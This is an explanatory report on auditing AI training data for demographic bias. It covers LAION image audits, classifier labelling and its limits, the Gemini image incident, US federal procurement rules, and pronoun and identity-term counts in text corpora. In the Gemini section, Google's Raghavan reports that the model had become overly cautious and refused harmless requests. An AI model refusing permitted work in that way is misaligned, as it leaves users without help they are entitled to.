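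For dataset 1, the distance from the population is ½ × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10, so in a set of 1,000 the team could replace 100 pictures of group A with 50 of B and 50 of C to match the population. Dataset 2 is just as close to the population and closer to equal shares, but it has no pictures of group C. A team should report the count for its smallest group alongside the distance.

Other measures make different assumptions. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, as a measure of coverage. It is 0.75 for dataset 1 and 0.67 for dataset 2, so it does penalise the missing group. But entropy is highest when all groups are the same size (1.10 for three groups), so a team that tries to maximise it is aiming for equal shares, perhaps without noticing. The "earth mover" distance may be better than the half-sum for age groups, because it accounts for how far apart the groups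 are. It counts replacing 30-year-olds with 40-year-olds as a smaller error than replacing them with 80-year-olds.

### The Gemini images of February 2024

In February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate pictures of people, using the Imagen 2 model. It turned the feature off about three weeks later. Users who asked for Nazi-era German soldiers had received racially diverse groups, and MobileSyrup (2024) reported that Gemini had also added non-white people to pictures of the US Founding Fathers.

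Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Gemini has users all over the world, so someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may want to see a range of people. But someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. He explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Over time the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

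Google wanted the share of each group to depend on the request, but Gemini applied one target to nearly everything. Raghavan does not specify whether the tuning meant further training or software that rewrote requests. Either way, it was a correction to a finished model or product, so the episode is not evidence that Imagen 2's training data contained too many Black or Asian soldiers in German uniform. Data checks can still go wrong in a similar way. If a team measures only the overall share of each group, a dataset can meet its target while its historical pictures are false, or miss the target because those pictures are accurate. Historical scenes therefore need a separate count and target.

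### The US dispute over "woke AI"

The Gemini images became a political issue in the United States. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which allows federal agencies to buy only those language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". Models must be truthful and put historical accuracy first, and must be neutral tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI. Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order attributes these changes to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy, whereas Raghavan described a mistake in tuning.

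The administration argues that people increasingly rely on AI for facts, and that the government is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to a social agenda. The order does not restrict private sales, and it lets vendors comply partly by disclosing their instructions to the model and their test results. Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist, welcomed the order as an end to federal purchases of systems that "default to black George Washington", in a post included in Legal Insurrection's *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI*.

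False pictures of George Washington are an easy case, but pictures of doctors are harder because the order does not define which shares count as unmanipulated. If the team adds women until they make up 40% of its pictures, the data becomes more accurate, as the first principle requires. But the team has also deliberately changed how often one sex appears, which resembles the practice the order condemns. If it leaves the data alone, the model will probably show a smaller share of women doctors than the workforce has. Equal shares would be even easier to challenge under the order, because they deliberately depart from the workforce.

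In December 2025, the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), guidance that gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model, system or data, and may ask for the results of bias tests. Although the order's main example concerns pictures, its definition covers only models that write text. For image generators, agencies need to follow the guidance only "where practicable". The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

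Putting the principles into contracts proved difficult. In June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, published a draft clause that would have required contractors to "ensure" compliance. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) notes that the draft listed the selection of training data among the ways ideological dogma could enter a model. Rebalancing a dataset could therefore have breached the contract.

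The final clause, in force since 19 October 2026, is milder. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that most references to "unbiased AI principles" were removed, and that contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually. The government may still test models for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause is a temporary departure from the GSA's regulations, and formal rulemaking has not yet followed. The Pentagon issued separate guidance in a memo of 20 October. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the memo told Pentagon buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them contract templates they can adapt.

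Many critics doubt that neutrality can be defined well enough to enforce. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, calls the idea "unworkable" in The American Bazaar and expects that AI companies will simply change their speech to suit the politics of the moment. A technologist interviewed by Allyn (2025) for NPR asked whether saying that measles vaccination is important now counts as political. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports similar concerns from lawyers and campaigners about the final GSA clause. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and fears that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center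 for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause, which is shorter than the drafts, leaves less room for such abuse.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy supports the aim of unbiased government AI but objects that the rules are too weak. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, points out that the budget office's guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires changes to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". She also criticises the government for continuing to use xAI's Grok after it produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust-denial talking points. The guidance does not require vendors to disclose where their training data came from, so a vendor can supply every document on the minimum list without revealing its data sources or what share of the doctors in them are women.

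## Checking image data for missing groups and harmful associations

Companies rarely publish their training data, so the most detailed checks of image data come from outsiders who study public datasets. One is LAION-400M, which the non-profit LAION released in 2021 as an open alternative to a private collection at OpenAI. It holds about 400 million image-caption pairs from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2021. The captions are "alt text", the descriptions that website owners attach to pictures for people who cannot see them. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tried to find and label every person in the dataset, then tested whether the imbalances they found predicted how image models behave.

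Earlier audits relied on words and samples. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) typed ordinary words into a search tool for LAION-400M and got pornography for many of them, including "Latina" and "aunty". To check whether the search tool caused these results, they counted captions. Of the 37,769 captions containing "Latina", 28.2% also had a term such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or web address. That word list is crude, since "hot" is often innocent, but LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the pictures in the whole dataset were unsafe.

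Two years later, *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) ran a hate-speech detector on samples of captions from LAION-400M and its successor LAION-2B, which has two billion image-caption pairs. The rate of hateful, targeted or aggressive captions was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset, though below 1% in both. Neither audit could count how many people from each group appeared in the images.

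### Finding and labelling the people

LAION distributes only web addresses, and pictures disappear from the web over time. Girrbach's team used a copy it had downloaded in September 2022, which contained 90.7% of the original pairs. The team ran YOLO11, a program that draws boxes around objects, and got about 277 million boxes for people. One person then checked 200 pictures and found that the boxes were right in 82.5% of them. The program had boxed something that was not a person in 10% and missed someone in 7.5%.

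The team discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because tests on shrunken pictures showed that below this size, programs' gender labels no longer reliably matched those given by people. This left 199,931,986 people in about 107.5 million pictures. The cutoff would also undercount any group that appears mostly in the background of other people's pictures.

Labelling 200 million people by hand is impractical, so the team built a smaller set of labelled examples and trained classifiers on it. For gender, it showed 3 million boxes to three multimodal models, InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6. Each model chose between only male, only female, both, and unclear. The team shuffled the options because models can favour a particular letter in multiple-choice questions. All three models agreed on male, female or unclear for about 73% of the boxes. The team drew 25,000 examples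 for each label from the boxes on which the models agreed. LLaVA almost never chose "both", so for that label the team substituted another model and accepted some boxes on which only two of the three models agreed.

For race and ethnicity, the team used seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. It searched the captions for country names and related terms, such as "Brazil" or "Hispanic" for Latino, and took a million boxes for each category. It kept a box only if all three models chose the category that matched the search term.

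In the Black category, 33.5% of the boxes passed this test, compared with only 2.7% in the Latino category. Some of the rejected boxes must show tourists in Brazil, or people too blurred to label. Others probably show Latino people whose appearance doesn't match what the models label as Latino. The classifier therefore learned the category from the people who matched best, and it is likely to miss many of the rest. The audit's low count of Latino people in LAION-400M may be partly due to this labelling.

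### How far to trust the labels

On test pictures not used in training, the gender classifier was right 97.2% of the time and the race and ethnicity classifier about 87%. These figures overstate the classifiers' accuracy, because nearly all the test pictures were ones on which three models had already agreed. On two other datasets with gender labels supplied by people, the gender classifier's accuracy was 95% and 90%. Girrbach and colleagues think about a tenth of the human labels in the second dataset are doubtful.

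They also asked two people to label 648 pictures and compared the results using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 faces, and each calls 80 of them White and 20 Black. If they assigned those labels at random, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the faces. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

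For race and ethnicity, the classifier agreed with each person nearly as well as the two people agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.638, compared with 0.654). If all eight labels (seven categories and "unclear") were equally common, 0.654 would mean that the two people agreed on about 70% of the pictures. They often disagreed about whether someone was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about whether someone was East Asian or Southeast Asian. For gender, the classifier and the people always agreed when both chose man or woman. They disagreed about whether the gender was clear, partly because the classifier sometimes guessed from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

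So the classifier's labels agree with one person's about as well as a second person's do. But kappa measures agreement rather than accuracy. If all three sets of labels reflect the same stereotype of what a Latina looks like, they will agree but can still be wrong about the woman in the picture.

Errors matter most for small groups. Suppose 100,000 people include 60,000 who are White and 1,000 who are Middle Eastern. A classifier that recognises 92% of the Middle Eastern people, and mistakes 1% of the White people for Middle Eastern, will label 920 + 600 = 1,520 people as Middle Eastern. That count is 52% too high, and 39% of the people in it aren't Middle Eastern. This problem is hard to see in a test set with equal numbers from every group, like the one in this audit.

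### Who is in the pictures

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, and the rest show both or are unclear. Only 17% of the pictures with people show men and women together. White people are the largest labelled group, at about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no clear race or ethnicity, so White people make up more than 56% of the rest. The true share may be higher still, because in tests the classifier labelled White people "unclear" more often than other groups. CC12M, a separate set of 12 million web pictures, has a similar make-up when the same classifiers label it.

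Captions show that countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia appear less often than their populations would suggest. Captions mention China most often, with 1.78 million pictures, but fewer than a quarter of these include a person large enough to label, compared with 36% for the United States. The dataset has more pictures of people for the United States, India and France than for China, which a check that counted only country names would have missed.

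Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) show in *Unmasking LAION-5B* how much results can depend on the labelling tool. They sampled about a million web addresses from LAION-5B, the collection of five billion image-text pairs that includes LAION-2B, but fewer than half of the pictures were still available to download. They found 79,902 usable faces and labelled them with two widely used programs, FairFace and DeepFace. Men made up 57–61% of the faces by FairFace's labels and more than 70% by DeepFace's. The gap between the programs was roughly twenty times the margin of error from sampling, which was about half a percentage point. Gupta and Brown also used DeepFace, so some of the shortage of women they reported may come from the program.

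The two programs did agree on the direction of most imbalances. Both found a White majority of 50–60% and a concentration of people aged 20 to 39. Both found that women were overrepresented among the young and men among the old, although the crossover was at age 30 with FairFace and 40 with DeepFace. A dataset could have equal numbers of women and men and still contain very few older women, so a check on gender alone would miss the shortage.

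### Crime words and negative captions

To measure association, Girrbach and colleagues collected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. They left out pictures where the group was mixed or unclear, and calculated the relative change in each group's share:

Δ = (share among pictures with crime words − overall share) / overall share

If a group's share is 3% overall and 6% among the crime-word pictures, its relative change is +1, or +100%.

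| Group | Relative change | Pictures found for every 100 expected |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 306 |
| Men | +57% | 157 |
| Black | +51% | 151 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 120 |
| Latino | +19% | 119 |
| South Asian | +13% | 113 |
| East Asian | −22% | 78 |
| White | −22% | 78 |

A group's share of the pictures with crime words depends on its share of the whole dataset as well as on the relative change. If Middle Eastern people were 3% of the dataset and White people 60%, the changes in the table would make them about 9% and 47% of these pictures. White people would still be by far the largest group.

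A crime word in a caption also doesn't mean that the person shown is a criminal. The list includes "arrest", "suspect", "prosecution" and "battery", so it will pick up images of police officers, lawyers and victims, and probably some advertisements for electrical batteries. But an image model still learns from the pairing of a man with the word "terrorist", whether he is a suspect or a minister giving a speech about terrorism.

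More seriously, the figure of +206% may be too high. The classifier learned to recognize "Middle Eastern" people from pictures whose captions named countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen, and many of those were probably news photographs of war. If it learned to rely on uniforms or rubble as well as faces, it will apply the label more readily in violent scenes and exaggerate the link with crime. Random mistakes would make a real link look weaker, because some of the people given the label would be White. The direction of the result is probably right, since the gap is so large, but people would need to check the crime-word pictures to determine its size.

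The tone of the captions follows a similar pattern. The team scored them with VADER, a program that adds up the positive and negative words in a text, and excluded neutral captions. Of the remaining captions, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people. But when the team ran the hate-speech detector from the 2023 audit, captions for women scored as hateful more often than captions for men, and many of the highest scores came from sexual content. A check that measured only average tone would therefore have made women seem better treated than men.

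### Themes that nobody listed in advance

A list of crime words can only find associations that somebody thought to look for. To find others, the team had InternVL3 write a new description of each of the 200 million people, and then measured which topics went with which groups. The measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

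PMI(group, topic) = ln [ P(group and topic) / (P(group) × P(topic)) ]

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 descriptions, 100 are of East Asian men and 50 mention martial arts. If the two were unrelated, about 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5 descriptions would have both. If 15 do, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln(15 / 5) = 1.10. If only 2 do, it is ln(2 / 5) = −0.92. A PMI of 0 means no association. PMI is the logarithm of lift, the ratio that Le Jeune and colleagues used to find stereotypes in stories.

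PMI is unreliable for rare topics. If only one of the 1,000 descriptions mentions falconry, and it happens to describe an East Asian man, the score is ln(1 / 0.1) = 2.30, which is higher than the score from the 15 descriptions about martial arts. Setting a minimum count before ranking topics by PMI is sensible.

Girrbach and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a text's numerical representation into recurring patterns, instead of counting words directly. They matched each pattern to the closest of 2,392 topics. Because they combined the scores from 24 such programs, the results are better for ranking topics than for giving exact ratios. Basketball ranked highest for Black men, with "assault" also near the top. The leading topics were Islam and firearms for Middle Eastern men; markets, fruit and vegetables for Southeast Asian women; men's health, ice hockey and ageing for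 White men; and beauty pageants, contraception and flowers for White women.

The team takes the everyday topics associated with White people as a sign that White people are the default in the dataset. This pattern is partly a result of how PMI is calculated. Like lift, PMI has a lower maximum for larger groups, so White people could not score as highly with any topic as smaller groups could.

Some of the matches are plainly wrong. "Java (programming language)" scored highly for Southeast Asian people because of the Indonesian island, and the team could not explain why "volcanic eruption" was matched with Black women. A person has to read the list before anyone acts on it. The model that wrote the descriptions also has its own biases. Crime words were rare in the descriptions, at 0.1–0.3%, but nearly three times as common for men as for women. The team could not fully separate what was in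 the pictures from what the model had added.

### Do the imbalances carry over to models?

Girrbach and colleagues next compared the gender balance in the data with the gender bias of models, across thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". They used only words that appeared in at least 100 captions. For each word, they took the pictures that showed only women or only men and calculated the share showing women. If "sailor" had 1,000 pictures, 600 with only men, 150 with only women and 250 with both or neither, the share would be 150 / 750 = 20%.

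One kind of model they tested was CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns each picture and each text into a list of numbers, and training moves the lists for a picture and its own caption closer together. The similarity between two lists therefore indicates how strongly the model associates a word with a picture. The team measured bias as

(average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

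If "sailor" had an average similarity of 0.21 to pictures of women and 0.24 to pictures of men, with a standard deviation of 0.03, its score would be −1, which indicates a stronger association with men.

The other models were Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. The team gave each model prompts such as "a picture of a sailor" until there were 100 pictures per word that showed exactly one person of clear gender, or until it had made 500 attempts. The team then calculated the share of women.

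To see how well the data predicted the models, the team drew the best straight line through the points, one for each word, and calculated R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors from the line) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

R² is 0 if the line predicts no better than guessing the average, and 1 if every point lies on the line. R² was 0.64 and 0.63 for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. For CLIP, it was 0.71 when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of pictures. Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that 60–70% of the gender bias can be predicted from the data. A second list of words, with more adjectives and other general terms, gave weaker results.

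An R² of 0.64 reduces the typical error by only 40%, because R² uses squared errors. If the share of women in a model's pictures varied between words with a standard deviation of 25 points, a forecast from the training data would still typically be off by about 15 points (25 × √0.36). That is accurate enough to identify which of 2,000 words are likely to cause problems, but not to guarantee that 30% of the people pictured for "engineer" will be women.

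R² also measures differences between words, so it misses a shift that affects every word equally. If a model's share of women were 20 percentage points lower than the data's for every word, R² would still be 1. Something like this seems to happen in Stable Diffusion, which produced mostly men for many words that went mostly with women in the data. An R² of 0.64 therefore doesn't mean that 64% of the bias comes from the data and 36% from bias amplification. The team also tried fitting curves instead of a straight line, but this raised R² by only one to three points.

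The line "explains" part of the variation only in the statistical sense, because the team measured finished models and never changed the data. The dataset and the models might match partly because both reflect the same web and the same society. The line predicted the results for the Stable Diffusion versions, which were trained on parts of LAION-5B, about as well as those for CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. This is reassuring for a developer who can check only a similar dataset, but it also shows that a dataset can predict a model's results without having been used to train it. To establish the cause, someone would have to train the same model twice, on data that differed only in its gender balance.

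The data is still very likely a cause, because these models have few other places to learn to associate sailors with men. But the test can't show how large the data's effect is, or how much outputs would change if a developer changed the data.

The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White. The test also worked poorly for crime words, even for gender. Nearly all of the 59 crime words common enough to test leaned male in both the data and CLIP, but how strongly a word leaned male in the data only weakly predicted how strongly it did in CLIP. The audit therefore did not show that the dataset's most alarming associations, between crime and Black or Middle Eastern people, transfer to models.

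*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), another paper by Birhane's group, compared a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M with one trained on the larger LAION-2B. The first labelled 14% of Black men's faces "criminal", and the second labelled 77.4%. However, Girrbach and colleagues describe a 2024 follow-up by Birhane's group with 14 models, in which the larger dataset made such labels more likely in some large models and less likely in some smaller ones. The amount of data therefore doesn't fully explain the results, and because the two datasets differ in many ways, the comparison can't show that captions about crime were responsible.

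### The case against labelling people by appearance

Many researchers object to this kind of labelling altogether. *REVISE* (2020), which introduced an early tool for measuring bias in image datasets, warned that neither gender identity nor sex assigned at birth can be inferred from a picture, and called perceived skin tone a poor proxy for race. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, add that guessing these attributes can entrench stereotypes, distress people who are mislabelled and undermine the results of studies that rely on the guesses.

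Girrbach and colleagues accept most of this. They call race a social construct and admit that their categories mix skin colour, geography and ethnicity. They also acknowledge that using two genders contributes to the erasure of non-binary people. In another dataset, human annotators chose "non-binary" for fewer than 1% of people, which probably reflects what annotators can see more than how many non-binary people were pictured. They recognise that later researchers may treat a large set of automatic labels as fact, and that the labels may help someone build a surveillance system.

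The team replies that image models also learn from appearance. A model that associates crime with men who look Middle Eastern has no access to how those men describe themselves, so perceived labels are the right ones for tracing the association's source. The team reports only group statistics, and it releases the gender and race labels and the classifiers on request to people who accept its terms of use. It also argues that a dataset of this size can't be checked without automatic labels.

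This is a good defence of the crime-word analysis and the transfer test, which concern what a model could learn from the way people look. It works less well for counts, because a classifier that recognises only the Latino people who fit a stereotype can't show whether Latino people are actually missing from the dataset. The terms of use also offer limited protection, since anyone with enough computing power could use the published method to make the same labels.

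### Asking people to describe themselves

The alternative is to ask the people in the pictures. Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI did this for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people agreed to the use of their pictures, were paid, and can withdraw at any time and keep the money. They reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry, and could choose more than one ancestry. Sony asked for pronouns rather than gender identity because pronouns are usually public already and reveal less.

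With these labels, Sony could measure what a model gets wrong about people instead of how closely it agrees with other observers. CLIP often got the gender wrong for people whose hair didn't fit the stereotype, such as those with long hair who use "he". It also chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", as if men were the default. When asked what crime the person in a picture had committed, BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, gave more toxic answers about people of African or Asian ancestry, even though the right answer was none. Both models are several years old, but a classifier in a data audit could easily make the same mistake about hair.

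Collecting pictures with consent is expensive. Sony paid almost $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, or $10.75 each, and rejected nearly two-thirds of them for reasons such as poor quality or faulty consent forms. Including about $450,000 more for legal work, quality checks and a data platform, each picture in the final set cost roughly $74, excluding staff time. At $10.75 per picture, a dataset the size of LAION-400M would cost over $4 billion.

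Self-reported labels can also be false. Some people appear to have sent in pictures of others for the money, and Sony removed 3,848 suspicious pictures. It then searched the web by hand for 400 of the remaining people and found pictures of 14 (3.5%). The effort to include groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, may have contributed to the problem, because vendors offered higher pay for them, which gave others a reason to impersonate them.

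Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, state that FHIBE's purpose is to evaluate fairness and robustness. It doesn't need to represent the world's population for that purpose, and it doesn't, since 44.7% of its pictures come from Africa and 4.4% from Europe. FHIBE can't replace a training set or be used to find out who is in one.

It could, however, make audits of training data more accurate. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues call for checking automatic labels against self-reported or human ones. A team could run its classifier on FHIBE, find out how often it mislabels each group, and correct its counts:

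corrected share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the earlier example of 1,000 doctors, the classifier recognised 80% of the women and mistook 2% of the men for women, so it labelled 21.5% of the doctors as women. The correction gives (0.215 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 25%, the true share. This works only if the classifier has the same error rates on both sets of pictures. People in FHIBE tend to be closer to the camera and nearer the centre of the frame than people in web pictures, so a classifier would probably do better on FHIBE than on LAION-400M, and the correction would be too small.

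## Checking text data for identity words, languages and places

Developers check text by counting words, such as pronouns and the names of groups and countries, and by estimating which language each document is in. They use these methods because most web pages give no clue about who wrote them, whereas a classifier can guess the gender of a person in a picture. Anyone with the data can easily repeat the counts, but interpreting them is harder.

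Outsiders can rarely check the training text of the leading models. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open text collection from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reviewed other developers' disclosures and found "next to nothing" about the pretraining data of Anthropic's Claude. Meta also kept the data for its 2023 language model Llama 2 private, but published counts from it.

### Pronouns and identity terms

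*Llama 2* (2023) reports how many documents in the English part of Meta's pretraining data contained each kind of pronoun. About 75% contained some form of "she", "he" or "they". Of those, 50.7% contained "he", "him" or "his", and 28.5% contained "she" or "her". Meta warned that the model might learn less about the contexts in which women appear, and might write "he" more often as a result.

These are counts of documents, so a biography of a woman and a match report with a single "her" each count once. Counting every pronoun instead can also mislead, because stories about one gender may use more pronouns. The share of female pronouns in a set of stories can then differ from the share of female main characters, as *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) notes. If each story about a woman has 12 pronouns and each story about a man has 8, a set with equal numbers of each will have 60% female pronouns.

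Meta also searched for identity terms from HolisticBias, a published list of words that describe people:

| Category | Documents with any term | Most common terms, as a share of those documents |
|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity | 19.5% | European 20.7%, African 11.5%, Asian 7.4% |
| Nationality | 14.8% | American 69.4%, Indian 16.5%, Chinese 16.3% |
| Religion | 7.9% | Christian 33.2%, religious 28.8%, spiritual 20.6% |
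| Sexual orientation | 6.7% | gay 14.8%, lesbian 4.3%, LGBT 4.0% |
| Gender and sex | 5.9% | female 50.0%, male 39.1%, feminine 5.4% |

"Female" was more common than "male", although "he" was more common than "she". Meta suggests this is because writers mention gender mostly when it is unexpected, as people did in LAION's captions. A high count for an identity word can therefore mean that writers treat the group as an exception.

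Meta left "straight", "white" and "black" out of its lists of top terms because people mostly use them in other senses, but they probably still count towards the category totals. The percentages for the five top terms listed under sexual orientation add up to only 30.2%, so at least 69.8% of the documents in that category contain none of them. The most likely reason is that many of these documents use "straight" in another sense, as in "a straight line". If so, the 6.7% in the table is a poor measure of how often the data mentions anyone's sexual orientation.

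*BeanCounter* (2024), a dataset of company filings, dropped "white", "Black", "straight" and several other words from its count after a review of examples, but kept "Christian" even though it is also a first name. Dropping ambiguous words avoids false matches, but it makes white people nearly impossible to count, since writers seldom use another word for them. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a study of several large text collections, uses a better method, searching for a racial term together with a word such as "man", "woman" or "people".

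Meta set no target for any of these shares. It presented the counts as a guide to what later training might need to correct, so they cover only the measurement part of a data bias check.

### Comparing the words near each group

To measure association in text, a team can compare how often a word appears in texts that mention women and in texts that mention men. Here is an invented corpus of eight texts, sorted by their pronouns:

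| Texts with "she" or "her" (20 words) | Texts with "he" or "his" (40 words) |
|---|---|
| She works as a nurse. | He trained as an engineer after he left the army. |
| The nurse examined her knee. | He asked the engineer why his train was running late. |
| She will nurse the baby. | He sat in the pub to nurse his second pint. |
| Her boss is an engineer. | He spent the whole of Sunday painting his garden fence. |

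The team counts each word, divides by the amount of text in its column, and takes the ratio:

ratio = (count in women's texts / words in women's texts) ÷ (count in men's texts / words in men's texts)

For "nurse" this is (3/20) ÷ (1/40) = 6, and for "engineer" it is (1/20) ÷ (2/40) = 1. "Engineer" appears twice with men and once with women only because there is twice as much text about men, which is why the ratio divides each count by the amount of text. If a word never appears in one column, analysts usually add a small number such as 0.5 to every count to avoid dividing by zero. Like pointwise mutual information, the ratio is unreliable for rare words.

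The team would conclude, on poor evidence, that the corpus strongly associates women with nursing and treats engineers evenly. Only one text describes a woman who is a nurse. In another, the woman is the patient, and two use "nurse" as a verb. The only engineer whose gender is known is a man, which the ratio of 1 doesn't show.

A larger corpus removes some of this noise, but only where the errors are equally common in both columns. "Nurse" in the sense of breastfeeding appears almost entirely with women, so it would inflate the ratio in a corpus of any size. Someone has to read a sample of the matches, or the team needs a program that analyzes whole sentences.

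*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* applied both kinds of measurement to the 2.1 million instructions and responses that Ai2 used in the first stage of post-training for its Olmo 3 models. Female nouns and pronouns were 7.7% more frequent than male ones, so a team that only counted words would have thought the data leaned slightly towards women. But a classifier that labelled which gender each text associated with a worker marked most mentions of the study's 15 occupations as male.

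Neither result predicted how far the model would shift towards women after post-training. The first stage of post-training alone multiplied the odds of a female worker by 2.31, enough to turn an even chance into 70%. According to the study, a 7.7% surplus is too small to explain that, and the occupations leaned towards men. By contrast, gender counts in LAION-400M predicted much of the difference between words in image models. The Olmo result comes from one small model and from post-training data, so it doesn't show that counts of pretraining text are useless, but it is a good reason to test the finished model as well.

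### The FineWeb check

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) includes a short bias analysis of FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text that the company Hugging Face released in 2024. The team searched a random sample of about 10 billion tokens for 11 terms: "man", "woman" and "non-binary"; "old" and "young"; and six terms for religion, including "atheist". "Man" appeared much more often than "woman", and "christian" much more often than any other religious term.

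The team then measured association with TF-IDF, a standard score for how specific a word is to a document. In its usual form, it is

score = frequency of the word in the document × ln(number of documents / number of documents that contain the word)

The second part is close to zero for words such as "the", which appear nearly everywhere. For each identity term, the team took the documents that contained it, scored the other words in them, and compared each score with the average across the related terms. These are the results for "dating":

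| Term | Score for "dating" | Difference from the average (0.143) |
|---|---|---|
| jewish | 0.212 | +0.069 |
| christian | 0.192 | +0.049 |
| muslim | 0.164 | +0.021 |
| hindu | 0.146 | +0.004 |
| buddhist | 0.133 | −0.009 |
| atheist | 0.009 | −0.134 |

The differences depend on which groups are in the table. Without "atheist", the average would be 0.169, and "muslim" would go from slightly above average to slightly below it. An association can also be strong when the difference is small. "Buddhist" is below average, yet "dating" scores about 20 times as high as "god" in the "buddhist" documents.

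"Singles", "personals" and "chat" also scored highly, so many of these documents are probably advertisements for dating sites. A model trained on thousands of advertisements for Jewish singles may learn that "singles" is a likely word after "Jewish", even though the advertisements don't portray Jewish people in any particular way. The obvious remedy would be to remove some of the advertisements, but a team that looked only at the scores might collect more text about Judaism instead.

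In FineWeb-Edu, a subset chosen for its educational content, the dating words were less prominent. "Man" was associated with "god", "war" and "king", and "woman" with "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother" and "family". The team considered these associations unsurprising in texts on history and health. This explanation is reasonable, but a model that learns to associate men with ruling and women with having children has still learned a stereotype.

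The team concluded that the biases it examined were "not strong", but it gave no threshold for calling a bias strong. It also did not test terms for race, nationality or disability.

### Checks on newer open datasets

Olmo 3 is one of the few recent model families whose developer releases all the training data, which made the outside study of occupations possible. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. To choose between data recipes, Ai2 built benchmarks covering science, medicine, mathematics, code and general knowledge. None measures social bias, so a recipe could make a group's representation worse without affecting the scores Ai2 used to choose.

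The training data for Apertus, a pair of open models from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, went through more checks. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Apertus* how they removed personal details, toxic text and pages whose owners had opted out of AI training. Their description of the filters and data sources doesn't include a count of pronouns or identity terms like Meta's.

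The nearest equivalent is a search for offensive words. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used for Apertus and searched them for two lists of slurs, obscenities and other harmful terms in several languages. One list produced 202.5 million matches for French, compared with 14.9 million for German and 18.5 million for Italian.

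French web pages are unlikely to be that much ruder. Three words, "con", "péter" and "bitte", account for 189.6 million of the French matches. All three can be vulgar in French, but "con" also means "with" in Spanish and Italian, "bitte" means "please" in German, and "péter" matches the name Peter because the search ignored capitals and accents. If the search covered text in other languages, as seems likely, most of these matches have nothing to do with French obscenity. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues point out that the most frequent matches in most languages were general words that are often harmless.

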